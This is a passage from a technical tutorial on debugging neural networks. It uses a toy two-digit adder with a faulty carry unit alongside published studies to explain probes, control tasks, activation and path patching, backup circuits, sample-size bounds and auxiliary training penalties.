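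*Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (Insa and Silva, 2011) gives the example of a sorting program that turns [1, 3] into [3, 1]. The program sorts the list [3] correctly but puts 1 in the wrong place when inserting it into [3]. Since it inserts 1 into an empty list correctly, the fault must be in the rule for inserting into a non-empty list, where the programmer wrote ≥ instead of ≤. Judging these four results is enough to find the faulty rule without reading the code.

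Across 28 programs, Insa and Silva found that checking steps one at a time required judging 51% of them on average, compared with 13% when each judgement split the remaining candidate steps as evenly as possible. Splitting the steps this way saves little in a network whose values are all readable directly, since a single run records them all, but it helps when every reading needs its own labels and probe. In a chain of 32 steps, five well-placed readings will find a step that receives a correct value and produces a wrong one.

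Numbers inside a network rarely match their expected values exactly, so the engineer also has to decide how large a difference counts as wrong. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, faced this problem when checking software that splits the training of a large model across many chips. They took the expected values from a trusted version that ran on one chip, but rounding makes even two correct versions differ slightly. To estimate how much, they ran the trusted version twice, the second time with random changes to the inputs about as small as the rounding error, and recorded how far each intermediate value moved. They treated a much larger difference between the single-chip and multi-chip versions as a sign of a bug. For two bugs they examined closely, the errors were about 100 times the rounding precision. They detected one of these bugs in 54 seconds, whereas it took 6 hours and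 40 minutes of training to show up as a 3% difference in the loss.

### Direct readings and probes

An engineer can read a value directly when one unit, or a reserved group of units, holds it in a known form, as in compiled networks and the adder's carry unit. Attention weights can also be read directly. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. To check whether a model had located that open bracket, they looked at how much of the closing position's attention went to it, which was at least 98% in their widest basic models. Direct reading involves no fitting, so it can't overfit. Nesting depth had no unit of its own, so they needed a probe to read it.

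The usual probe for a yes-or-no value is

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations the probe reads, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the value is 1. To train the probe, the engineer runs the network on many inputs, records h each time, and labels it with the correct value y, which is 0 or 1. Gradient descent then adjusts w and b to reduce

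−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

while the network's own weights stay fixed. The gradient with respect to w is (p − y)h, so each example moves w towards h when p is too low and away from h when p is too high. For a value with more than two options, the probe has a separate list of weights for each option and picks the one with the highest score.

The probe has to suit the way the network stores the value. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and tried to read the first digit of the answer it was about to give. A probe that treated the digit as a single number, w · h + b rounded to the nearest whole number, did badly at every layer. A probe with separate weights for each of the ten digits was right about 92% of the time in the last few layers. So was one that projected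 the activations onto a plane and read the digit from the angle:

digit = (10 / 2π) · atan2(w1 · h, w2 · h).

The digits apparently lie around a circle, with 9 next to 0, so no straight scale can represent their arrangement. An engineer who tried only the rounding probe would have wrongly concluded that the digit wasn't there.

It is also safer to train the probe on inputs the network gets right and then apply it to the ones it gets wrong. Suppose the adder's carry unit holds 0.1 for sums below 10, 0.3 for sums of 10 to 12 and 0.9 for larger sums, and the rest of the network treats 0.3 as no carry. A probe trained on all 100 pairs would put the cut-off between carry and no carry at about 0.2, so it would report the correct carry for every pair and miss the fault. A probe trained only on the 76 pairs that the network gets right would put the cut-off near 0.5 and expose all 24 failures. However,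 the probe may be less reliable on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

### When the probe computes the answer

A probe that can read the adder's two units digits, u1 and u2, can compute the carry without using the carry path. The expression u1 + u2 − 9.5 is positive exactly when there is a carry, so even a linear probe would give the right carry for all 100 pairs, including the 24 that the carry path gets wrong. Letting the probe read only the carry path's output avoids this problem, but that is harder in a transformer, where the residual stream may hold the original digits alongside the carry.

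In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the model answered half of the examples wrong, yet the better probes recovered the first digit of the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Either the model contained the right answer and failed to output it, or the probes were doing the addition. At layer 5, probes could already read the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. A probe able to add should have found the answer there too, but the probes found it reliably only in much deeper layers. They cautiously conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result. This test is useful but not decisive, because the deeper layers might hold the digits in a form that is easier to add.

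Hewitt and Liang introduced a more general check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo's training gave it no information about these tags, so a probe could do well only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

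| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe in this comparison was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it was much better at memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer or using fewer training sentences helped reduce memorisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help. A linear probe is a sensible default, but it can miss information. In finding which word in a sentence another word depends on, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and the simpler one 89.0%.

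Testing a probe on ordinary held-out data doesn't rule out memorising, because the same words appear in both the training and the test sentences. The adder has the same problem, since there are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers but only 100 pairs of units digits, so a new sum can contain a pair that was in the training data. The engineer should hold out whole pairs of units digits in both orders, such as 5 + 7 and 7 + 5.

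A selective probe can still mislead. The probe that computes u1 + u2 − 9.5 has three adjustable numbers, too few to memorise random labels for 100 pairs, so its selectivity would be high even though it would be wrong about the carry path. Low selectivity isn't conclusive either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked like the least selective one tested, although other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network can't contain the information needed for a random task. In this case, each tag depends only on the word's identity, which language models do represent.

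A control works best when it targets the shortcut the engineer suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could succeed by using a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average margins were 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

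Running the probe on an untrained network is also useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can give equally plausible results on networks with random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, for example, a linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors identified 96.3% of parts of speech, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer.

Another approach is to measure what the activations add to something the probe could already read. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline B together with the activations h, and another on B alone, with zeros in place of h. The score is

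performance(B, h) − performance(B, 0).

This can correct a false impression that a value is fading from layer to layer. When Hewitt and colleagues subtracted the baseline's score from each layer's score, part-of-speech information in ELMo fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With their method it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, so most of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already contained. In the adder, with the two units digits as the baseline, even a working carry unit would score zero because the digits alone determine the carry, so a zero wouldn't show whether the unit works.

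### Readable but not used: BAGEL and Chameleon

A probe can lead the engineer to information that the network contains but doesn't use. In harder versions of the bracket task, the depth predicted by Sharma and colleagues' probe had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions the probe found did not affect the network's accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for a probe that detects whether statements are true. The internal features most closely aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as features chosen partly by how active they were.

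A November 2026 study shows how differently the same comparison can turn out in two models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models that handle both text and images. They wanted to know whether these models use visual representations to solve spatial problems given only in words, such as whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start. For each model, they took the direction v between its average activity for text and its average activity for images. They then removed some or all of that direction during a run:

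h ← h − α(h · v)v,

where α sets how much to remove. If spatial problems suffer much more than logic problems, v is a usable causal handle, meaning a direction that an engineer can change to affect one ability without doing much to the others.

They also trained probes at each layer to distinguish 250 navigation problems from 250 logic problems. One probe read all the activations, and another read only the single number h · v. For comparison, they trained probes on 22 random directions. The table compares Meta's Chameleon-7B with the part of ByteDance's BAGEL that interprets images. (BAGEL has a separate route for generating them.)

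| | Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | BAGEL, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of probe on all activations | 100% | at least 99.9% |
| Accuracy of probe on h · v | 100% | 72.9% |
| Lead of the h · v probe over random directions, in standard deviations | about 1 at most | 2.65 |
| Extra loss on spatial problems after removing v | 33.2 points | −7.3 points, no reliable effect |

In Chameleon, removing v at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points, while logic accuracy rose by 5.6. In BAGEL, removing part of v from layers 21 to 27 did not reliably produce this pattern. Removing 16 directions at once lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on the spatial problems, but by 32.3 on the others. BAGEL's spatial information seems to be mixed with information it uses for other tasks.

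The probe on all the activations could not have predicted this difference. Navigation problems contain words like "left" and "forward", logic problems contain "True" and "and", and a probe can separate them by vocabulary alone. The probe scored 100% at every layer of Chameleon, including layer 20, where removing v did nothing. Comparing the h · v probes with random directions would have been misleading, because it made BAGEL look like the better candidate. In a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, removing v had a very large effect, but a probe on that direction identified the type of problem only 54.0% of the time, below the 82.5% average for random directions.

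BAGEL may still use the information in a way these tests missed, because Zhang and colleagues tested only linear directions and small groups of them. A direction from BAGEL's image-generating route could be used to steer the model, with a gap of 16.8 points.

### When several values are wrong at once

If one wrong value feeds into the others, it is the natural place to start. If two wrong values lie on separate paths and both have correct inputs, there are two faults, and the engineer should trace each one separately. If nearly every value is wrong from the first layer onwards, the labels may be incorrect, as they were for the trained network in the first section whose two units had roughly swapped roles.

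The engineer can't always work out by hand what a later part should have produced from the bad value it received. In one bug that Jiang and colleagues studied, a mistake in the first module made the values in almost every later layer differ from those in the trusted version. They identified the faulty module by overwriting the inputs of every module, so that each received the same data in both versions and no error could pass from one module to the next. In the adder, the engineer would feed the correct carry to the tens path and find that its total is right for all 100 pairs.

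One fault can also hide another, so the engineer should read the values again after each repair. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes very small language models that failed at three-digit answers. After a repair to how they laid out the digits, they turned out to use the hundreds position as a marker for an incoming carry rather than as a digit. Training examples targeting this mistake raised the share of exact answers from 0% to 4.5% on problems with an incoming carry, while a similar amount of other data made almost no difference. Most answers were still wrong because fixing the carry had exposed the next fault.

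### When every value looks right

If every reading matches its expected value and the answer is still wrong, the fault should lie between the last reading and the answer. Before looking there, the engineer should check whether the readings are too coarse. In the first section's other broken adder, for example, rounding the carry to 0 or 1 would hide the difference between 0.6, which doesn't affect the tens path, and 0.9, which does.

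A network may also contain the right value but not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model picked the wrong one of about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer still identified the correct candidate 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. Because the final layer is so close to the output, an engineer who found this would next look at how the model turns its final activations into an answer.

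A reading from an early layer is much weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe on another model, Emu3, could tell whether a series of moves ended ahead of or behind the start 90.4% of the time, although Emu3 answered only 12% to 18% of the navigation problems correctly. They conclude that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. But the probe did best at the embedding layer, where the network has hardly begun to process the words. The probe itself may have computed the endpoint from the instructions, much as a probe can add the adder's units digits. The engineer could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the network computes intermediate values missing from the original list, such as the position after each move.

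## Testing whether one path causes the failure

A wrong intermediate value doesn't always cause the wrong answer. Later parts of the network may not use it, a second path may compensate for it, or another fault may make the answer wrong anyway. To find out whether the value matters, the engineer changes it during a run, leaves the rest of the network to run as usual, and checks how the answer changes, if at all.

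### The effect of changing a part

In the adder, the suspect is the carry unit. If the engineer replaces c with the true carry on all 100 pairs of units digits, accuracy rises from 76% to 100%. Replacing the units digit with its correct value changes nothing, because it was already right. More generally, the effect of setting a part V to a value v is

effect of V = average over x of [ m(N(x; V ← v)) − m(N(x)) ],

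where N(x) is the network's output for the input x, the arrow means "replace with", and m is a measure of how good the output is. The network recomputes everything that depends on V, and v may differ from one input to the next, as the true carry does. If m is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect of correcting the carry is 1.00 − 0.76 = 0.24, and the effect of correcting the units digit is zero.

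Statisticians define causal effects in much the same way. Course notes from Northeastern University give the average causal effect as

E[Y | do(X = x1)] − E[Y | do(X = x0)],

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has set and not merely observed. The difference matters in the adder. The carry unit fires only when the units digits are large, so comparing runs where it fired with runs where it didn't would mix up the effect of the carry with the effect of the digits. Setting c by hand on the same input keeps the digits the same.

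Accuracy is a coarse choice for m. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.4 would leave every answer unchanged, even though it would move the carry most of the way to its threshold of 0.5. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024) prefer a continuous measure, usually the network's score for the right answer minus its score for a particular wrong one. They also advise checking the two scores separately. A failing network typically gives the wrong answer a high score, so an intervention that only damages the network can lower that score and look like an improvement.

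### The effect of changing one path

Changing a part affects everything that reads from it. In the leaky adder described earlier, setting c to exactly 1 changed the answer for 27 + 35 from 62 to 60, because the output also took its last digit from c. To test only the route from the carry unit to the tens path, the engineer has to change what the tens path receives without changing what the output receives. The answer then stays at 62, so the test provides no evidence that this route causes the failure.

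Let V be the sender, R the receiver, and W everything else that R reads. The effect of the path from V to R is then

r = R(v, W(x))
effect of V → R = average over x of [ m(N(x; R ← r)) − m(N(x)) ].

The first line computes the value the receiver would have if only the sender's message had changed. The second line inserts that value into an otherwise ordinary run.

This method is called path patching. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes certain sentences. Each sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after words like "John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For each sentence they made a second version with three unrelated names, and then tested the connections between attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention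 layer. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the network on both sentences and record every head's output.
2. Prepare another run on the original sentence. Give the sender its value from the second sentence and hold all the other heads at their original values.
3. Carry out that run, letting the MLPs recompute.
4. Record what the receiver would compute from these inputs.
5. Run the original sentence again with the receiver set to the recorded value, recompute everything after it, and compare the result with the original.

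Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks indirect routes, in which the sender influences the receiver through a third head. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, then four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, then the heads that feed into those four. The full circuit has 26 heads.

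Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its result to what it received. The output is

f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0,

where x0 to x3 are four copies of the same input, one for each path. Suppose f0 doubles its input and f1 triples it. An input of 1 gives 12. Changing only x3 to 0 gives 6, so the path through both layers accounts for 6 of the 12. Changing both copies that pass through f0 gives 4, so f0 has a total effect of 8, of which 6 goes through f1 and 2 goes straight to the output. The path effects add up neatly here because the network only multiplies and adds.

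Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to check a well-known account of how a small transformer continues repeated text. The account involves a few routes into two attention heads. These routes scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the two heads and 100% means matching the network's loss on every example. Adding some plausible extra routes raised the score only to 48.6%, which shows that a sensible description of a path can still leave out most of what the path does.

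### Restoring a failing run and breaking a working one

An engineer can insert a correct value into a failing run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, or a wrong value into a working run, which they call noising. Denoising tests sufficiency, which is whether correcting this part is enough to correct the answer. Noising tests necessity, which is whether the right answer depends on this part. Both tests give clear results on the adder.

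| Intervention | Runs tested | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the true carry | All 100 | 76 | 100 |
| Insert the true units digit | All 100 | 76 | 76 |
| Flip the carry | The 76 that were right | 76 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring a late part can correct the answer without fixing an earlier fault, because the late part's value already includes the contributions of the parts before it. For example, if the engineer inserts the correct tens total instead of the correct carry, accuracy also rises to 100%, although the tens path works perfectly. A successful restoration therefore shows that the fault lies at or before the restored part, so it makes sense to restore the earliest wrong value first, as the adder's engineer did with the carry.

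The two tests can also disagree. Suppose an answer needs both A and B, and both are wrong in a failing run. Restoring only one does nothing because the other is still wrong, but breaking either one in a working run ruins the answer. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one repairs the answer, but breaking only one in a working run does nothing because the other still works. An engineer who uses only one of the tests can therefore miss some of the parts involved.

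*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against the common overstatement of calling a set of parts "the" mechanism because changing them changes a behaviour. The experiment doesn't rule out other parts that could do the same job. Strictly, calling a part necessary also means that the answer to a particular input would have been different without it, and an average over many inputs doesn't establish that.

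### Choosing the replacement value

The result of an intervention depends on the value the engineer substitutes. The table shows five options for the adder's carry, c, on 27 + 35, assuming that c is always exactly 0 or 1 in normal runs.

| Replacement for c | Answer to 27 + 35 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 52 | Zero can have a meaning of its own, here "no carry" |
| Average over all 100 pairs (0.21) | 52 | It removes only what varies among the averaged inputs |
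| Random noise | 52 or 62 | The result depends on how much noise there is |
| Value from 28 + 35 | 62 | The other run has to be right about the carry |
| Correct carry (1) | 62 | The engineer must know the value and how the network stores it |

Wang and colleagues found that replacing a head's output with zeros gave noisy results. Later parts of the network may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and a zero also removes that constant. They used averages instead. All their original sentences repeat a name, so an average over those would have preserved the fact that a name was repeated, which the network needs for the task. So they averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact.

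Substituting a value from another input gives the engineer more control over what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". Copying in activity from "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model deal with the landmark. To find the parts that deal with the language, the engineer can copy activity from an Italian version instead. The test can reveal only parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

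For debugging, the source run must also compute the copied value correctly. The adder's carry unit fires for 8 + 5 = 13, so copying c from 28 + 35 fixes 27 + 35. Copying it from 26 + 35 does nothing, because the carry unit also fails to fire for 6 + 5 = 11. An engineer who used that source would wrongly conclude that the carry path doesn't cause the failure.

Inserting the known correct value avoids this problem, but it is possible only when the network's structure is known. It is simplest when one unit holds the value as a plain number. If the value is spread over hundreds of units, the engineer may know that the carry should be 1 but not what each unit should hold, and then has to copy the units' activity from runs where the carry is right.

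A correct replacement value can still be too strong to show which part is broken. In the first section's other broken adder, the carry unit correctly holds 0.6 for sums of 10 to 12, but the tens path responds only to values above 0.8. Inserting 1 fixes that adder's answers too, which would suggest that its working carry unit is faulty. Inserting 0.6 distinguishes the two adders. The original then outputs 62, because its tens path responds to anything above 0.5, while the other still outputs 52. Replacement values should therefore include the weakest ones that the part produces when it is working.

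### Values the network never meets

An intervention can push a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may do little to explain the original failure. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that replacing activity with zeros inherently creates such a state.

Noise can have the same problem. In *APEX* (2026), Ren, Luo and Li added random noise to every layer of image classifiers and worked out what happens as the noise grows. They showed that the activity at a layer can be written as

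σ·v + r(x),

where σ is the strength of the noise, v depends on the noise and the network but not on the input x, and r(x) stays below a fixed limit however large σ becomes. With enough noise, the first term swamps the second and the prediction stops depending on the input at all. A wrong answer under heavy noise would therefore be poor evidence against any particular path. Too little noise is also unhelpful: Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than one influential study used, a language model can recover the right answer despite the corruption.

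Values copied from real runs are safer individually, but together they can form combinations that don't occur in real runs. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a network for recognising handwritten digits with simplified versions of it, copying some internal values from a run on a second image into both networks. One simplified version, which kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer, gave the same answer as the full network 99.0% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Because agreement can depend this much on the interventions used, a claim that two networks respond alike should specify which interventions were tested.

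### Backup paths

Suppose the adder has a backup unit, b, which reads the two units digits and c. It outputs 1 when the digits sum to exactly 10 and c is off, and the tens path adds b to its total. The carry is still wrong on 24 pairs, but the answer is now wrong on only 15, because b adds the missing 1 on the nine pairs that sum to 10. On those nine pairs, the wrong carry doesn't cause a wrong answer.

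Inserting the true carry raises accuracy from 85% to 100%. Flipping the carry in the 85 working runs breaks 76 of them and leaves the other nine right, because turning c on turns b off. But if the engineer holds b fixed while inserting the true carry, as path patching requires, the network outputs 70 for 27 + 33 instead of 60. The test itself causes this error by setting both c and b to 1. Each value is ordinary, but the network never produces them together.

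The backup, b, is harder to find once the carry unit, c, works, because b then never fires and removing it changes nothing. Setting c to 0 on the nine pairs also changes nothing, because b fires in its place. The engineer has to set both to 0 at once to see that those nine answers normally depend on c.

Wang and colleagues found the same behaviour in GPT-2 small. When they replaced all three name movers with averages, the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, including some that had contributed little before. The researchers suspect that training with dropout had made the network robust to missing parts, but they didn't test this. Backups don't usually hide the whole effect of removing a part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later parts made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

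Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to search for backups. The engineer names a set S of primary parts. For every other part u, the method measures how much removing u changes the output while S is present, and then how much it changes the output after S is gone:

score(u) = size(z_S − z_S,u) − size(z − z_u).

Here z is the network's list of output scores, the subscripts show which parts are removed, and "size" measures how much a change affects the predicted probabilities. In the adder with a repaired carry unit, removing b affects those probabilities only after c is removed, so b gets a positive score. A unit with no role in the task scores zero.

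Gong and colleagues prove that, while the primary parts work, a fully dormant backup can have the same activity, gradient and removal effect as a part that does nothing. No score based on those measurements can tell the two apart until the engineer removes the primary parts, so it helps to compare measurements from before and after that removal.

They tested the method on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. S was the three name movers, and the targets were the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified. Removing the name movers reduced the score gap only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The table shows how well different rankings of the remaining 141 heads picked out the backups. Each value is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random head that isn't a backup, so guessing would score 0.5.

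| Ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Another ranking came close, at 0.93, without removing anything. It ordered the heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers. But removing its top eight heads reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less well than removing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest.

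As a control, Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Using those sets as S gave an average score of 0.40, so the score depends on which parts are missing and not just on how badly the network is disturbed. The result also held, with scores between 0.961 and 0.974, when they replaced heads with averages, noise or values from other inputs.

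They then checked whether the selected heads compensate. After removing the name movers, they held the eight top-ranked heads at their original values so that these heads could not respond. The score gap fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight heads.

Still, only four of the eight known backups ranked among the top eight heads. In twelve tests that included other mechanisms, the scores agreed with the measured compensation in the right direction eleven times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs someone to name the primary parts, S. This is an obstacle in an ordinary trained network, but an engineer who knows the structure already has a candidate for S in the path under test.

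### Two faults at once

Testing one part at a time can also wrongly rule out a broken part. Suppose the original adder, without the backup, has a second fault in its tens path, which doesn't use the carry. All 45 pairs that need a carry now fail.

| Correction | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Carry unit only | 55 |
| Tens path only | 76 |
| Both | 100 |

Correcting the carry alone has no effect, so an engineer who tested only that correction would stop investigating it. Correcting the tens path alone gains 21 correct answers, and correcting both gains 45. The additional 24 come from an interaction, which means that the effect of one correction depends on whether the other is in place.

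*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effects activation replacement assigns to single components include such interactions without separating them out. A search that ranks components one by one can therefore miss those whose importance depends on others. An engineer who knows the network's structure can make corrections in the order of computation, leaving each one in place while testing the next. In the doubly broken adder, the carry correction would still be in place when the engineer corrected the tens path, and accuracy would rise from 55% to 100%. Undoing each correction in turn would then show that both are needed.

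A part isn't necessarily faulty just because removing it improves the answer. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lower the correct name's score, so removing them raises it. They suggest that these heads may keep the network from being too confident when it is wrong.

### How well interventions recover known roles

These methods are hard to judge on a language model because nobody has a full list of the true roles of its components. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a system of 24 components with roles fixed by design. Three components were critical. Three pairs were redundant, meaning either member could do the job, and three pairs were complementary, meaning both members had to work. Two more pairs each had a working component and a standby copy. The other five components did little or nothing.

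Tomaszewski hid the roles from a learning program and let it run 88 interventions on each of 20 versions of the system. It removed every component once, removed 56 pairs, and tried eight substitutions. The damage C from an intervention was the average squared change in the output probability, divided by that probability's normal variance. For a pair i and j, the interaction was

J(i, j) = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j).

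J is positive for a redundant pair, because removing one member does little damage but removing both does a lot, and negative for a complementary pair, because removing either member already does all the damage. In the adder with a repaired carry unit and a backup, removing c reduces the number of correct answers by 36, removing b doesn't change it, and removing both reduces it by 45. The interaction is 45 − 36 − 0 = 9, which is the number of input pairs the backup can handle.

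The program and the simpler method of removing components one at a time both ranked the critical components perfectly. The program did better at finding redundant pairs, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, against 0.01 for adding up the effects of single removals. It predicted the sign of J correctly for 58 of the 60 redundant pairs. It did badly on complementary pairs, scoring 0.02 and getting the sign right only 18.3% of the time.

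These failures occurred partly because the program tested only 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and Tomaszewski deliberately held back one redundant and one complementary pair from each system. Removing both members of a complementary pair would show the negative interaction, because the design guarantees it. The program had to infer this from other pairs, whereas an engineer who knows the structure can choose which pairs to test.

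The results also show that single-part tests can seem more reliable than they are, because most pairs don't interact. Adding up the damage from single removals predicted the damage from untested pairs with an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.027 for the program. On the pairs chosen for their interactions, the error from addition rose to 0.054, about twice the program's. The 24-component system is much tidier than a trained network, so the perfect result for critical components is probably an upper limit.

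### How many inputs a causal claim needs

The adder's engineer can test all 100 pairs of units digits, but most networks have too many possible inputs for that. An effect measured on a sample could then be partly luck. For any score between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a standard bound on the number of inputs needed:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With 738 inputs, the measured average lies within 0.05 of the true average with at least 95% probability. An engineer who tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and reports the most striking one needs a stricter standard, because one head may stand out by chance. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by 144 raises the requirement to 1,732 inputs per head.

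The formula assumes that the engineer chooses n in advance. In practice, people often look at the results as they come in and stop when the effect seems clear, which makes a lucky streak more likely to pass as a finding. Asiaee's method gives limits that remain valid however often the engineer looks. It works like a series of bets. For each possible true average m, an imaginary stake starts at 1 and is multiplied after every result B by

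1 + λ(B − m),

where λ is a bet chosen from the earlier results. If m is the true average, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So when the stake against some m reaches 20, the engineer can rule out that m with 95% confidence. The bets pay off quickly when the results vary little.

Asiaee applied this to restoration experiments on the name-completion task. The score was the share of the lost performance that an intervention recovered,

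recovery = (g_patched − g_failing) / (g_working − g_failing),

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where g is the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names. Restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 0.972 on average. The betting method needed 102 inputs to establish that the true average was at least 0.90, while a simpler method that also allows repeated looks needed 1,875. Restoring just three name movers recovered 0.964, which is less surprising given that late parts already include the work of earlier ones.

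An engineer may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. Asiaee allows this by giving less weight to results from interventions the engineer has oversampled. The inputs themselves must still be a random sample. In one test on the digit network, targeting interventions this way roughly doubled the number of trials needed to confirm a high score, from 64 to 131, but it was more useful for finding failures.

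An average can hide a problem however many inputs are tested. An average recovery of 0.97 could mean that every input recovers almost completely, or that 3% of inputs don't recover at all. When rare failures matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the inputs with the largest unexplained effect and studying them separately, in case the network handles them by a different route. In the adder with a backup, correcting the carry changes no answers for sums of 10 and repairs every answer for sums of 11 and 12. Reporting only the average gain of 15 points would hide the backup.

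## Designing the auxiliary penalty

Interventions traced the adder's failures to its carry unit, but more practice at addition won't repair it. The tens path counts a carry only when c is above 0.5, so raising c slightly from 0.1 leaves the answer to 27 + 35 at 52. The derivative of the task loss with respect to c is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the carry path as it is. An auxiliary penalty avoids this obstacle by measuring the error at c itself. Training then minimises

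total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

where λ again sets how much the penalty counts.

### Correcting the carry unit

Suppose the carry unit computes

a = 4.39 × (u1 + u2 − 12.5)
c = sigmoid(a),

where u1 and u2 are the two units digits. It then holds 0.9 when the digits sum to 13 and 0.1 when they sum to 12, as they do in 27 + 35. For a yes-or-no value like the carry, the usual penalty is the cross-entropy, the same loss that trains a probe. For 27 + 35, the correct carry y is 1, so the penalty is −log 0.1 = 2.303. With λ at 0.5, the penalty adds 1.151 to the loss. Its gradient with respect to a is

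λ(c − y) = 0.5 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.45.

Because it is negative, gradient descent raises a and pushes the carry unit towards firing.

If every step raised a by the size of this gradient, c would go from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.21, 0.28, 0.36, 0.44 and then 0.51. The answer would stay at 52 for five steps and change to 62 on the sixth. An engineer who watched only the accuracy might give up too early, so it helps to plot the penalty as well.

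Squared error, (c − y)², would be a poor choice here. Its gradient with respect to a is 2(c − y) × c(1 − c), and c(1 − c) is almost zero when c is close to the wrong label. For digits that sum to 10, c is about 0.00002. The cross-entropy gradient, before it is multiplied by λ, is then very close to −1, but the squared-error gradient is about −0.00003, so training would hardly improve the unit's output on the nine pairs that sum to 10.

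### Which weights the penalty reaches

Gradients travel backwards, so the penalty on c reaches every weight that helps compute c and no later weights. In the adder, these are the carry unit's weights and, through u1 and u2, the weights of any earlier layers that read the digits. The units path also uses those earlier layers, and the engineer has no reason to change them, since the units digit was right for all 100 pairs.

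One way to protect them is to freeze them, which stops every loss from changing them. Another is a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a value forward unchanged but sends no gradient back. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made this selective with a mask m:

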